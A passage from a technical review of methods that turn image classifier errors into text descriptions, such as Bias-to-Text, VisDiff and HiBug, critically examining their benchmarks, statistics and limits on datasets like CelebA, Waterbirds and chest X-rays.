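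Neither column shows what share of the errors a keyword accounts for. If men were one in twenty of the blond faces, an accuracy of 38.2% on men would account for about 22% of the errors. The keyword would still be worth acting on, but correcting those errors would leave most of the mistakes in place.

### A correlation of −0.95

The score seems to track accuracy almost perfectly on another dataset, Waterbirds, which consists of composite pictures of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. In the training data, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on the matching subgroup, so higher scores go with lower accuracy.

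For the Waterbirds correlation, Kim and colleagues use an AUROC as the "accuracy". In the CelebA table, accuracy is, among images whose captions contain the word, the share that the classifier gets right.

An AUROC over keyword similarities is close to a restatement of the score. Suppose the similarities of the errors and of the successes each follow a bell curve with the same spread σ, and let s be the difference between the two averages, before any multiplier. The probability that a random success fits the keyword better than a random error is then

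AUROC = Φ(−s / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a gap of 0.012 and a spread of 0.02, for example, the AUROC is about one third. As s grows, the AUROC must fall. If σ is similar for all keywords, ranking them by score and ranking them by AUROC gives the same list in reverse.

To the extent that the AUROC and the score use the same CLIP similarities, a strong negative correlation between them is partly a result of how they are computed. The correlation shows that the score is a reasonable summary of how well a word separates errors from successes, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier does badly on the images a person would say the word describes. The CelebA accuracies are a more independent check, because they count mistakes within a group that the captions define, and they do not follow the order of the scores.

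Waterbirds is also a favourable case because it contains one deliberate correlation, and its forests, beaches and lakes are all versions of two backgrounds, land and water. A portrait collection, by contrast, has many overlapping attributes, some of them rare.

### Labelling groups and retraining

A keyword is easy to reuse in a text prompt. Once "man" is on the list, CLIP can compare every training image with prompts such as "a photo of a man" and sort the images into groups without manual labels.

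Kim and colleagues tested how well Bias-to-Text recovers the group labels that CelebA and Waterbirds already have. They compared it with Domino, with the SVM method of Jain and colleagues, and with JTT ("just train twice"), which treats the images that a first classifier gets wrong as the neglected group. Bias-to-Text did best in the curves they report.

The comparison tests how useful a group's name is more than how well a method can find one. CLIP is good at telling men from women, so a method that has found the word "man" will label the groups well. The other methods have to infer group membership from the pattern of errors, and many of those errors have nothing to do with gender.

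The labels are still useful. When Kim and colleagues retrained the CelebA classifier with a procedure that focuses on the worst-performing group, accuracy on that group rose from 47.7% to 90.4%. This is good evidence that the keyword "man" corresponds to a real weakness in the classifier. But researchers had studied the gender correlation in CelebA for years, so the result doesn't show that the method would find an equally useful keyword for an unknown weakness.

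Kim and colleagues also replaced the captioner, the keyword extractor and the scoring model with alternatives, and the best-known keywords still appeared. This is reassuring for words like "man", which almost any captioner would write for a portrait of a man, but less so for features that most captioners leave out, because a replacement captioner would usually leave them out too.

In *Revisiting B2T*, an independent group (El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues, 2025) repeated much of the work to check five of the original claims, using both the published code and their own re-implementations. They confirmed that the method can extract keywords from the captions of misclassified images, can identify whether a word represents a bias, and does better than the other discovery methods. They only partly confirmed that adding the keywords to CLIP's prompts makes CLIP a better classifier.

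They rejected the fifth claim, that the keywords help find wrongly labelled images in a dataset, because they could not find relevant labelling errors this way. This matters for interpreting the keywords because an image counts as misclassified whenever the prediction and the label disagree, and the keywords don't show which of the two is wrong.

### Keywords that rest on very few images

The score does not require a keyword to describe many errors. *Clarify* (2024), which presents a system for collecting people's descriptions of model errors, includes a list of Bias-to-Text keywords in which "street lamp" has a score of 3.32 and an accuracy of zero. Only one image had "street lamp" in its caption, and the classifier misclassified it.

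The risk is greatest when the classifier makes few mistakes in a class. Six misclassified images give only six captions, and 20 keywords will use up most of their vocabulary. An object that is prominent in one or two of the images can then get a high CLIP similarity score. To address this, *Say My Name* (2024) drops keywords that appear in less than a set share of a class's captions. It then compares the remaining keywords with what distinguishes the captions of correctly and incorrectly classified images. The threshold removes one-off objects, but it will also remove a real weakness that is rare.

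*Clarify* compares the keywords with descriptions that people wrote after looking at a model's predictions. Each description divides the images of a class in two, and the minority split is the part the model performs worse on.

| Source of the description | Accuracy on minority split | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| People using Clarify | 21.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias-to-Text keywords | 45.2% | 44.3% |

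The people's descriptions picked out much harder images, and retraining on them helped, while retraining on the keywords slightly reduced accuracy. So the large improvement on CelebA may not extend to less well-known weaknesses.

The developers of the competing system made this comparison, and some of their users struggled too. Some wrote descriptions as general as "the model is wrong" or described the class itself, and others noticed only large, obvious objects. *Clarify* suggests giving people automatic keywords as a starting point. This seems sensible, because a person can easily see that "street lamp" describes only one photograph.

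### Finding the bias without the errors

Bias-to-Text needs misclassified images that reveal the bias. Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, point out that these may not exist. Validation images usually come from the same source as the training images. If every blond person in the training data is a woman, the validation set may contain no blond men either, and the classifier will seem accurate until someone uses it on images from another source.

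Méndez and colleagues therefore examine the classifier's decision boundary instead of its mistakes. Their method applies to a simple kind of classifier, a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image vectors, that chooses between two classes. The boundary between the classes is flat, and a vector n of length one points straight across it from class 0 to class 1. To test the concept "eyeglasses" on portraits, they take the CLIP vectors of two texts, "person" and "person, eyeglasses", and compute

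cos α = n · (v(person, eyeglasses) − v(person)) / ‖v(person, eyeglasses) − v(person)‖

The fraction is the direction in which the added word moves the text, as in the method of Jain and colleagues. Here, n separates the classifier's two predictions rather than errors from successes, as it does in their method. A value well above zero means that the concept pushes the classifier towards class 1, and a value well below zero means that it pushes towards class 0.

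The candidates are about 160,000 phrases from a large collection of image captions. Many high-scoring phrases will be legitimate evidence for the class, such as "sunglasses" for a classifier that detects glasses. A language model removes these and leaves the phrases that shouldn't matter, such as "blonde hair".

To compare the two methods, Méndez and colleagues made biased versions of CelebA and Waterbirds by removing images until a chosen concept was correlated with a chosen class. They then measured which concept affected each classifier most and checked whether each method listed it.

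| Dataset | Method | Right concept first | Right concept in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (over 4,000 versions) | Bias-to-Text | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| CelebA (over 4,000 versions) | CUBIC | 21.3% | 37.3% |
| Waterbirds (12 versions) | Bias-to-Text | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds (12 versions) | CUBIC | 29.2% | 70.8% |

The Waterbirds results don't show which method is better. Twelve versions with two classes each give 24 cases. The percentages correspond to eight successes against seven for first place, and 15 against 17 for the top five. The difference on CelebA is far larger.

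Part of that difference, however, comes from the design of the test. In some versions the link between concept and class has no exceptions. The validation images come from the same reduced dataset, so none of them can reveal the bias, and Bias-to-Text could name the concept only by luck. Such cases occur in practice, so including them is fair, but the table doesn't show how the methods compare when errors that reveal the bias are available. CUBIC's own list of five concepts also lacked the right one in more than 60% of the CelebA cases.

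A concept that pushes the classifier towards a class also has to be turned into a failure hypothesis and tested. If "water" pushes towards "waterbird", we would expect the classifier to mislabel landbirds on water, but confirming this requires pictures of such birds. The size of the push is hard to interpret without a comparison. When Méndez and colleagues trained on Waterbirds data with no link between class and background, the classifier's measured dependence on water was only 2.1 on a scale up to 100, yet the concept still scored 0.045. With a perfect link, the dependence was 74.1 and the score was 0.133.

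Other methods look for suspicious keywords in the dataset without using the classifier's errors. *BiasEdit* (2026) takes keywords from every image and ranks them by mutual information with the class, which measures how much knowing whether a keyword applies helps in guessing the class. In its comparison on Waterbirds and on a set of young and old faces, the keywords from Bias-to-Text changed a great deal with the share of images that go against the correlation, while its own stayed consistent. *BiasEdit* treats this variation as a fault, which it is for someone checking a dataset. But a classifier trained on less biased data makes different mistakes, and a developer studying a particular classifier needs a description that changes with those mistakes.

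*ConceptScope* (2025) also works without captions. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then looks for features that often occur with a class but are not part of it. On datasets with a planted attribute for each class, it did substantially better than methods that train a classifier and analyse its failures. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains an image generator to exaggerate any bias in the data, then captions the generated images and counts the words. For Waterbirds, the most frequent words describe the surroundings.

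All of these can catch a correlation before it causes a visible error, but they can't show that a given classifier relies on it, because a classifier may learn to ignore a feature that correlates with the class.

A ranking also doesn't show which keywords should be irrelevant to the class. Water is a misleading cue for a waterbird, but a beak is a good one. With Bias-to-Text, a person reads the list and decides. *MAVias* (2025) instead tags each training image, uses a language model to identify the tags that are irrelevant to the class, and trains the classifier to ignore them.

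### What one word cannot express

Kim and colleagues found the keyword "flower" for ImageNet images of ants that the classifier mistook for bees. The natural explanation is that the classifier has seen so many bees on flowers that it classifies an insect on a flower as a bee. But the keyword doesn't specify whether the ant has to be on the flower or whether a flower anywhere in the picture is enough. A developer would have to choose which version to test, because each requires different photographs.

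Scoring keywords one at a time can also hide errors that depend on a combination of attributes. Suppose a face classifier misclassifies half of the people who have both a hat and a beard, but only 5% of everyone else. If a fifth of the people wear hats and a fifth have beards, independently of each other, the error rate is 14% for hats and 14% for beards, against 6.8% overall. "Hat" and "beard" then look like two mild weaknesses, when the classifier has one severe weakness on people with both. A three-word keyword could express the combination, but only if the words occur next to each other in a caption.

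A sentence such as "an ant sitting on a flower" or "a bearded man in a hat" avoids both problems, but it is harder than a keyword to count in captions or reuse as a group label. There are also far more possible sentences than words, so a method that produces sentences needs a way to propose good ones.

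## VisDiff: describing the difference between two sets of images

Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiff for a task they call set difference captioning, which means finding a description that is true of images in set A more often than of images in set B. A language model proposes descriptions, and CLIP tests each one on every image. When VisDiff is used to describe a classifier's errors, set A contains the misclassified images and set B is the contrast set.

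VisDiff does not depend on a classifier, so it can compare any two sets of images. Dunlap and colleagues used it to compare ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs. Classifiers trained on ImageNet score 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. With ImageNetV2 as set A and ImageNet as set B, VisDiff's top description was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the slightly later dates of the ImageNetV2 photographs explain part of the drop.

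### One pair of sets, step by step

One pair in the benchmark compares people riding racing horses (set A) with people riding dressage horses (set B). Each set contains 100 photographs from a web search.

VisDiff draws 20 random images from each set and captions each one with the model BLIP-2. The captions average about 41 characters. One from set A reads "a group of jockeys and horses are racing on a green field". Another describes a cowboy on a bucking horse at a rodeo, because the web search returned some images that don't quite fit. The captions from set B mention a black horse in an arena and a rider at the London Olympics.

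GPT-4 receives both lists and is prompted to name ten distinct concepts that are more likely to be true of set A. The concepts must be worded like captions, because CLIP scores them later, and must not start with phrases such as "more of" or "presence of". VisDiff runs three rounds with fresh samples, which gives up to 30 candidates. "Horse racing events" is one candidate for this pair.

CLIP then compares each candidate with all 200 photographs, including those not described to GPT-4. In an invented example, "horse racing events" has similarities of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.24 with three racing photographs, and 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20 with three dressage photographs. The racing photograph has the higher similarity in eight of the nine possible pairs of one racing and one dressage photograph, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. "People on horses" fits both sets equally well and would have an AUROC near 0.5.

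VisDiff ranks the candidates by AUROC and drops those that fail a t-test at a significance level of 0.05. The test checks whether the two sets' average similarities differ by more than chance would explain. This filter is stricter for smaller sets. If the similarities follow bell curves of equal spread, a candidate needs an AUROC of about 0.58 to pass with 100 images per set, but only 0.51 with 10,000. With 30 candidates, one or two would be expected to pass by chance even if the sets didn't differ.

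### What the benchmark measures

Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, a collection of 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of the pairs, they had GPT-4 write two short descriptions that differ in one respect, then took the top 100 Bing images for each. They sorted these pairs into 50 easy (dogs or cats playing in a park), 50 medium (SUVs or sedans on a road) and 50 hard (sushi with salmon or with tuna, men wearing Rolex or Omega watches). The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with altered versions, such as cartoons of the same objects or synthetic images of them at dusk, with 500 images in each set.

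GPT-4 also marks the descriptions, giving a full mark to one that means the same as the correct description, half a mark to one that is true but too broad or too narrow, and zero otherwise. Top-1 accuracy is the average mark of the highest-ranked description, and top-5 accuracy is the average of the best mark among the top five. On the hard pairs, VisDiff has a top-1 accuracy of 61% and a top-5 accuracy of 80%. Because the 61% can include half marks, VisDiff's top description may have named the exact difference in fewer than 61% of the pairs.

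Using GPT-4 to write the pairs, propose the answers and mark them is a little circular, since it may favour wording like its own. To check its marking, Dunlap and colleagues had four people mark 200 proposed descriptions, and GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.80 with the people's average. Some of its marks are still odd. For example, it gave "green apples" only half a mark when the correct answer was "green apples in a basket", even though the other set showed red apples in a basket.

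People don't find all of the differences either. For each pair of image sets, three annotators wrote down the differences they saw, usually one or two, before seeing the official answer. On average, they accepted the official answer as correct for 96% of the pairs and as the best description for 93%, but it matched something they had written for only 76%. VisDiff's scores over all 187 pairs come to about 75% for its top description and 90% for its top five. So VisDiff does roughly as well as a person, although the annotators judged their own matches and GPT-4 judged VisDiff's.

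### Captions, grids and subtracted vectors

The system's proposer suggests candidates, and its ranker scores them. Dunlap and colleagues tried three kinds of proposer. The first used the captions. The second showed a vision-language model, either LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-4V, the 40 sampled images in a single grid of four rows and ten columns. The third averaged BLIP-2's internal vectors for each sample, subtracted one average from the other and had BLIP-2 turn the result into text.

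The two alternatives to CLIP as the ranker gave a yes-or-no answer to whether each image contained the candidate. LLaVA-1.5 answered from the image itself, and Vicuna-1.5, a language model, answered from the image's caption.

| Proposer | Ranker | Altered ImageNet | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (BLIP-2, GPT-4) | CLIP | 78 / 96 | 88 / 99 | 75 / 86 | 61 / 80 |
| Image grid (GPT-4V) | CLIP | 86 / 92 | 95 / 100 | 75 / 87 | 57 / 74 |
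| Image grid (LLaVA-1.5) | CLIP | 27 / 39 | 71 / 81 | 39 / 49 | 28 / 43 |
| Subtracted vectors (BLIP-2) | CLIP | 68 / 85 | 48 / 69 | 13 / 33 | 12 / 23 |
| Captions (BLIP-2, GPT-4) | Questions about images | 78 / 88 | 78 / 99 | 58 / 80 | 38 / 62 |
| Captions (BLIP-2, GPT-4) | Questions about captions | 42 / 70 | 60 / 92 | 49 / 77 | 31 / 61 |

Each cell gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy in percent. Dunlap and colleagues write that captions beat the other proposers by a large margin on every part of the benchmark, but their results don't support this for GPT-4V. GPT-4V's top description was better on the easy pairs and the altered ImageNet images, and just as good on the medium pairs. Captions were four points better on the hard pairs, a difference of two pairs out of 50. Dunlap and colleagues chose captions partly because they were cheaper.

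Squeezing 40 images into one picture loses detail, which explains the result on the hard pairs. Captions lose detail too, but Dunlap and colleagues argue that GPT-4's reasoning ability makes up for it. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions almost ten times as long, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 51% and 70%. Giving GPT-4 more than 20 captions per set also made the results worse, perhaps because the relevant details get lost in a long prompt.

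Subtracting vectors works only for some kinds of difference. "Clipart of a dog" minus "a dog" leaves something like "clipart", which is why the method does fairly well on the altered ImageNet images. "Cat" minus "dog" has no obvious meaning, and most of the other pairs also replace one subject with another. Misclassified blond men and correctly classified blond women differ in the same way.

CLIP was clearly the best ranker. Its cosine similarity measures how well an image fits a description, whereas a yes-or-no answer only records whether it fits. CLIP also needs much less computation, because it converts each image and each candidate description to a vector only once. Testing 30 candidates on 10,000 images takes 10,030 vectors, compared with 300,000 questions if every image-candidate pair needs its own.

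Using GPT-4's own order instead of a ranker lowers accuracy on the hard pairs to 54% and 68%. The exact ranking formula matters less. Ranking by the difference between average similarities, as Kim and colleagues do for keywords, gave 60% and 76%.

### When the two sets overlap

The benchmark's pairs are much more cleanly separated than a classifier's errors and successes. In one pair, nearly every image in the first set shows salmon and nearly every image in the second shows tuna. A classifier's errors usually have several causes, and its successes include many images of the same kinds as the errors.

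Dunlap and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by swapping images between the two sets in each hard pair. At 100% purity, no images are swapped. At 40% purity, each set keeps 70% of its own images and takes 30% from the other. At 0% purity, half of the images are swapped, so the sets no longer differ. Top-1 accuracy in these runs was 63% at 100% purity, 49% at 40% and, as expected, nearly zero at 0%.

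Purity determines how often a failure hypothesis fits the images in each set. If a description originally fitted all of set A and none of set B, then at 40% purity it fits 70% of A and 30% of B. This 40-point difference is the same as for attribute A, the common one in the invented example at the beginning. VisDiff can find a weakness that common and that concentrated among the errors. Attribute B, the rare but severe one, had a difference of only 4.8 points, close to the end of the scale where VisDiff finds almost nothing.

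The comparison is inexact because the hard pairs differ in subtle ways, and a real weakness may be easier to see. But an error set also contains unrelated mistakes and wrong labels, which could lead to additional candidates.

### People interacting with objects

Dunlap and colleagues applied VisDiff to classifier errors. Set A contained the ImageNet images that two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, both got wrong, and set B contained correctly classified images. The two highest-ranked descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects", which suggests that the classifiers do worse on images that contain people.

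However, the sets pooled all 1,000 classes, so a description may reflect which classes are hard rather than which images are hard within a class. "Electronics and appliances", another of the top five descriptions, seems more like a group of classes than a condition that makes an image difficult. People may also appear more often with certain kinds of object, which may be hard to classify for unrelated reasons.

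The effect of people was small. The ResNets were about three points less accurate when people were present, according to a follow-up check with a person detector on classes that had about as many images with people as without. For ResNet-50, this would put people in about 52% of the errors and 49% of the successes. Going by VisDiff's noise experiment, the method would have almost no chance of finding a difference this small. It may have found this one because pooling the classes made the gap larger, or because CLIP's averages are more precise over thousands of images than over 100.

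Dunlap and colleagues also worked within single classes when they compared two classifiers. On images of tobacco shops, CLIP was right 96% of the time and ResNet-50 was right 50% of the time. VisDiff compared the images that only CLIP got right (set A) with the rest of the class, and its top description was "sign hanging from the side of a building". This fits other researchers' findings on CLIP's sensitivity to text. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so set A can have contained only 23 to 25 images, and each sample of 20 covered most of them. That left hardly any new images on which the ranker could test the proposed descriptions.

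### Models that read many images

In 2023, 40 photographs had to be combined into one crowded image before a vision-language model could process them together. Newer models accept many separate images, so the captioning step is optional. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of proposers using one such open-weight model, Qwen3-VL. They kept the three rounds and the samples of 20 images per set, but replaced CLIP with SigLIP 2, a newer model that also scores images against text.

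Their benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, contains pictures of road users and other traffic objects. It has 180 pairs of sets from web searches and 140 pairs from driving datasets, which they sorted using either the datasets' own annotations or CLIP. They also tried a single pass, in which the model receives 100 images from each set and proposes and ranks the differences itself.

| Method | Web images | Driving images, sorted by annotations | Driving images, sorted by CLIP |
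|---|---|---|---|
| Images, then ranker | 73 / 88 | 56 / 78 | 64 / 80 |
| Captions, then ranker | 70 / 83 | 60 / 83 | 63 / 81 |
| Subtracted vectors, then ranker | 33 / 45 | 20 / 28 | 41 / 55 |
| Single pass, no ranker | 64 / 85 | 53 / 70 | 49 / 62 |

A model that reads the images directly is now about as accurate as one that reads captions, which Truetsch and colleagues attribute to progress in vision-language models. It isn't clearly better, even though it doesn't depend on what a caption mentions, so a developer can choose whichever method is more convenient.

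A separate ranker still helps, especially on the sets that CLIP sorted. Truetsch and colleagues think this is because CLIP includes some images that don't fit, which the ranker can average over but a single look at a sample can't. The comparison may also slightly overstate the ranker's benefit, because a CLIP-like model is good at recognising the differences that CLIP used to build the sets.

The single pass has a more serious weakness when the sets are mixed. At 0% purity, where both sets have the same composition, it still named the original difference in 35% of cases. Truetsch and colleagues explain that two kinds of image remain visible in the mixture, and the model can report them as if they separated the sets. This could give a developer a false failure hypothesis. For example, if half of the errors and half of the successes show men and the rest show women, the model might report that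 the errors show men. A ranker that scores every image would place "men" near 0.5.

Truetsch and colleagues also tested what happens when most images have nothing to do with the difference. They added unrelated but similar images to both sets, and defined concentration as the share of original images that remains. Accuracy was stable down to a concentration of about 0.5 and then dropped quickly. The single pass was the first to drop. No method was reliable at very low concentrations. These matter in traffic, where some objects are rare; only 42 of the 784,444 vehicles annotated in one driving dataset are ambulances.

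With enough images, the ranker can still confirm fairly weak differences that the proposer happens to suggest. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston and found supporting evidence for all eight top descriptions. One of these, "People wearing work vests", had an AUROC of about 0.54, which for an attribute that is either present or absent means a difference in frequency of about eight percentage points. Some of the evidence was indirect, such as Singapore's higher average temperature.

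### Describing each set in full

A richer description of each set might give the proposer more information than 20 short captions. Riccio, Galati and colleagues (2025) built ImageSet2Text, which summarises one set of images at a time, and tested it on VisDiffBench.

ImageSet2Text gathers facts about a set of images by asking questions. It samples ten images, and a language model writes a question about them, such as which colours are visible in the desert. A vision model answers the question for each image, and the language model condenses the answers into a guess, for example that the desert is golden yellow. WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific, supplies a broader version of the guess ("warm colour") and alternatives that would contradict it.

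The system then checks the guess on the whole set, starting with the broader version. For each image, it checks whether the closest text in CLIP's vector space supports or contradicts the guess. CLIP similarities have no natural threshold, so the system compares how close each image is to the different texts instead. If at least 80% of the images support the guess, the system adds it to a graph of facts and uses it to ask more detailed questions. When no new facts turn up, a language model writes the graph out as a paragraph.

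To find differences, Riccio and colleagues ran this method on both sets in each pair and gave VisDiff's proposer the two resulting graphs instead of the captions.

| Pairs | VisDiff | With ImageSet2Text |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88 / 99 | 90 / 99 |
| Medium | 75 / 86 | 77 / 89 |
| Hard | 61 / 80 | 66 / 82 |

The scores are equal or higher throughout, but the gains are small. Five points on the hard pairs is two and a half pairs out of 50. The contradicting texts also cause some mistakes, because neighbouring WordNet entries can both be true of an image, and CLIP can't tell some entries, such as "tea" and "tea-like", apart. On a five-point scale, 198 people rated the descriptions 4.29 for clarity but 3.76 for accuracy.

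The 80% rule is a larger obstacle for error sets. It suits the benchmark, where almost every image in a set shares the distinguishing feature, but an attribute found in 60% of the errors would never enter the graph. Lowering the threshold would add that attribute, along with many features that the successes share.

### Looking for rare differences

Random sampling makes rare attributes hard to find, whether a model is given captions or images. If 5% of the errors show an attribute, a sample of 20 errors contains one such image on average, and none 36% of the time. Over three rounds, the attribute will almost certainly appear at least once. But a language model is unlikely to mention surfboards if only one of the 20 captions does.

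Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, tested VisDiff on such cases. They made pairs of large photo sets that differ only in some of their images, from about 5% to 50%. For example, both sets show dogs, but one includes dogs with surfboards and the other includes dogs with motorcycles. In five of the six categories tested, VisDiff's scores tended to fall as the distinguishing images became rarer.

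Their own system, LatentDiff, chooses the images to describe instead of sampling them. It trains a small classifier f to tell from an image's CLIP vector x which set the image comes from, so that

f(x) ≈ log(p_A(x) / p_B(x))

where p_A(x) and p_B(x) are how common images like x are in sets A and B. A large positive value marks an image that is much more typical of A. BLIP-2 captions the ten most extreme images on each side, and GPT-5-mini describes the difference between the captions. This resembles the SVM method of Jain and colleagues, but the words come from captions of the extreme images instead of a fixed list.

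Another branch of LatentDiff uses a sparse autoencoder, as *ConceptScope* does. It finds features that are active more often or more strongly in one set and names them with the closest words from a list of 20,000. The fixed vocabulary again limits what can be described, so Flora and colleagues combine the two branches.

Each answer's score is the cosine similarity between its text vector and that of the correct word, such as "surfboard". VisDiff averaged 0.30, LatentDiff's autoencoder branch 0.55 and its caption branch 0.47. Combining three candidates from the autoencoder branch with two from the caption branch gave 0.68. Part of this advantage may come from making several attempts, since the caption branch alone reached 0.62 with five candidates. But LatentDiff's scores hardly depended on how rare the distinguishing images were, which is what matters for finding uncommon errors.

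Flora and colleagues also ran VisDiff on its original benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the proposer. It scored 0.70 on the easy pairs, 0.65 on the medium pairs and 0.52 on the hard ones. These scores measure text similarity, so we can't compare them with the 61% from 2023 to tell whether the newer language model does better. For a pair that contrasts lace with satin wedding dresses, the answer "wedding dresses" would get a moderate score even though it misses the difference.

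### Images that general models don't understand

VisDiff can fail on specialised images. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets with differences that radiologists had approved, such as fluid around the right lung in one set and none in the other. Its top-1 accuracy was 1.75%, equivalent to one pair out of 57.

They then replaced its parts one at a time. The last column below gives the accuracy when a correct description anywhere on the full list counts, which measures the proposer without the ranker.

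| System | Top 1 | Top 5 | Anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 2% | 4% | 29% |
| With captions from a medical model | 10% | 31% | 78% |
| With a medical version of CLIP as well | 29% | 58% | 78% |
| RadDiff, the complete system | 47% | 68% | 90% |

Medical captions made the largest difference to which descriptions the system could propose, but the right one rarely came first until a medical model also did the ranking. A developer who gets poor descriptions from VisDiff could use the same comparison to find out which part to replace. If a good description is on the list but far down, better captions won't help much.

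Most of the remaining gains came from repeated rounds, in which RadDiff shows the proposer its best candidates from the previous round and asks for improvements. This raised top-1 accuracy from 33% to about 45%. Zooming in on the relevant parts of the X-rays added about two points, equivalent to one more correct pair. Giving the proposer the images as well as the captions had earlier added about four points. On the 13 hardest pairs, the complete system scored only 23%.

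Replacing the generated captions with radiologists' reports raised overall accuracy to only 51%. Shen and colleagues conclude that the medical model's captions are good enough for this task. Developers working with other specialised images, such as satellite or factory photographs, would need a captioner and a ranker that work as well on those images.

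## HiBug and HiBug2: tagging every image first

VisDiff can easily miss an attribute that appears in only a few of the errors. HiBug avoids this by tagging every validation image with the same set of attributes and counting the mistakes under each tag. Chen, Li and Xu (2023) demonstrate HiBug on a classifier that judges whether the person in a CelebA portrait is wearing lipstick. They trained the classifier on biased data so that it would rely on gender.

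### From one question to a table of tags

The user first asks ChatGPT for attributes that suit the task. For faces, these included hair colour, age, gender, face shape and whether the person has a beard. The user then chooses which to keep.

BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, supplies the tags. To save time, it first answers questions such as "What colour is the person's hair?" about a few representative portraits, and its answers become the possible tags. BLIP then gives every portrait in the dataset the best-fitting tag for each attribute. This produces a table with one row per portrait and one column per attribute.

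HiBug can calculate accuracy from this table for one tag at a time, or for groups of portraits that agree on every attribute. One such group is young white men with brown hair, a pensive expression, and no beard or makeup. The classifier is right on 60% of them, compared with 91% of all validation portraits. Each portrait belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the program needs only one pass through the data. With 4,536 possible combinations and 20,000 images, this took about a second.

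However, grouping images by their full combination of tags divides the data very finely. If the classifier does badly on pensive men of any age and hair colour, their portraits will be scattered over many groups, and each group's seven-tag description will be much narrower than the real weakness.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the model also did poorly on new images from the weak slices. They took the slices where validation accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's overall accuracy and measured its accuracy on matching images from a separate pool.

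| Task | Accuracy, all slices | Accuracy, weak slices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick or no lipstick | 90.7% | 80.4% | 10.3 points |
| 200 retail products | 77.8% | 53.9% | 23.9 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 87.3% | 77.4% | 9.9 points |

The tags predict errors, since accuracy on the weak slices was lower in all three tasks. But for lipstick and ImageNet, gaps of 20 points or more shrank to about 10, partly because the lowest accuracies among many small slices often reflect chance as well as difficulty.

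They also turned the weak ImageNet slices into prompts for an image generator. The classifier got 37% of the resulting pictures wrong, compared with 17% of pictures generated from the class name alone. Some of these errors may be the generator's, because it doesn't always draw the class and attributes in the prompt.

### Rare cases and spurious correlations

HiBug also suggests why the classifier fails, using two rules. A tag marks a rare case if the classifier often fails on images with that tag and few training images have it. It marks a spurious correlation if the tag and one of the classifier's predictions occur together more often than a set threshold. For the lipstick classifier, HiBug reported "sad" and "pensive" as rare cases, and a correlation between "female" and the prediction "lipstick". Repairing the rare case "sad" requires more images of sad faces of any kind, while repairing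 the correlation requires images of women without lipstick and men with it.

HiBug's rule for correlations uses the classifier's predictions without checking whether they are correct. Suppose 80% of the women in the validation set wear lipstick and the threshold is 70%. A perfect classifier would predict lipstick for 80% of the women, and HiBug would report a spurious correlation. Comparing the predictions with the correct labels would avoid this false alarm.

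The two causes can also overlap, as with CelebA's blond men, whose rarity creates the correlation between blond hair and women.

Chen and colleagues retrained the lipstick classifier with 8,000 extra images chosen from its weak slices, then ran HiBug again. Only the tag "sad" remained on the list. But validation accuracy rose only from 90.6% to 91.5%, and a tag can leave the list by moving just past a threshold.

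The benchmark released with *Domino* is a better test of the rules because it contains classifiers with known weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on the 457 classifiers with a planted correlation stronger than 0.7, and on 99 with a planted rare case.

| Planted weakness | Exact name or synonym | Also counting close answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 72.6% | 84.9% |
| Rare case | 66.6% | 80.8% |

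For correlations, a close answer is another tag of the same attribute, such as "female" when the planted tag is "male". This seems fair because a classifier that links lipstick to women also links its absence to men. For rare cases, a close answer is a narrower tag, such as "latte" for "coffee".

When the threshold was raised from 0.7 to 0.8, the share of correlations that HiBug named exactly fell to 64.2%, even though the remaining correlations were stronger. Wrong tags may explain this, because they make a correlation look weaker than it is. A planted correlation just above 0.8 can therefore fall below the threshold when HiBug measures it.

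These figures are higher than Domino's naming rates of 41% for correlations and 35% for rare cases, but the comparison favours HiBug. Its test left out nearly half of the 880 correlation problems because their correlations were too weak, while Domino's figure includes correlations as weak as 0.2. Chen and colleagues also suggest multiplying Domino's naming rate by its precision in finding the groups, about 50%, which would reduce its success rate to about 20%. This probably counts the same failures twice, since a cluster that misses the planted group will usually get the wrong name.

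### Better attributes and a fixed list of tags

Muxi Chen and Qiang Xu developed HiBug2 with Chenchen Zhao to address two problems with HiBug's lists. The attributes mostly described the main object and left out its surroundings, and the tags were inconsistent. For a pose-estimation model, which locates people's joints in a photograph, HiBug's tags for age included "young", "teens" and "12". A photograph of a twelve-year-old could end up in any of these slices, so a weakness on children would be split between them.

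HiBug2's attributes describe the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including its lighting and sharpness. Like HiBug, it asks a GPT model for attributes directly, but it adds two more specific kinds of request. In the first, it shows the model two images of the same class and asks which attributes would distinguish them. This can reveal variation in the dataset that a language model wouldn't list by itself. In the second, it asks for attributes that make the task difficult. For a classifier, these are attributes that could make one class look like another, and for object detection and pose estimation, they are features that make things hard to locate, such as one object hiding another.

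GPT then writes a list of possible tags for each attribute. An attribute such as "is the object occluded" gets only "yes" and "no", while attributes of things that may be out of view also get "not visible". HiBug2 checks a subset of the validation images and adds any missing tags. It then tags the whole dataset, choosing one tag from the list for each attribute.

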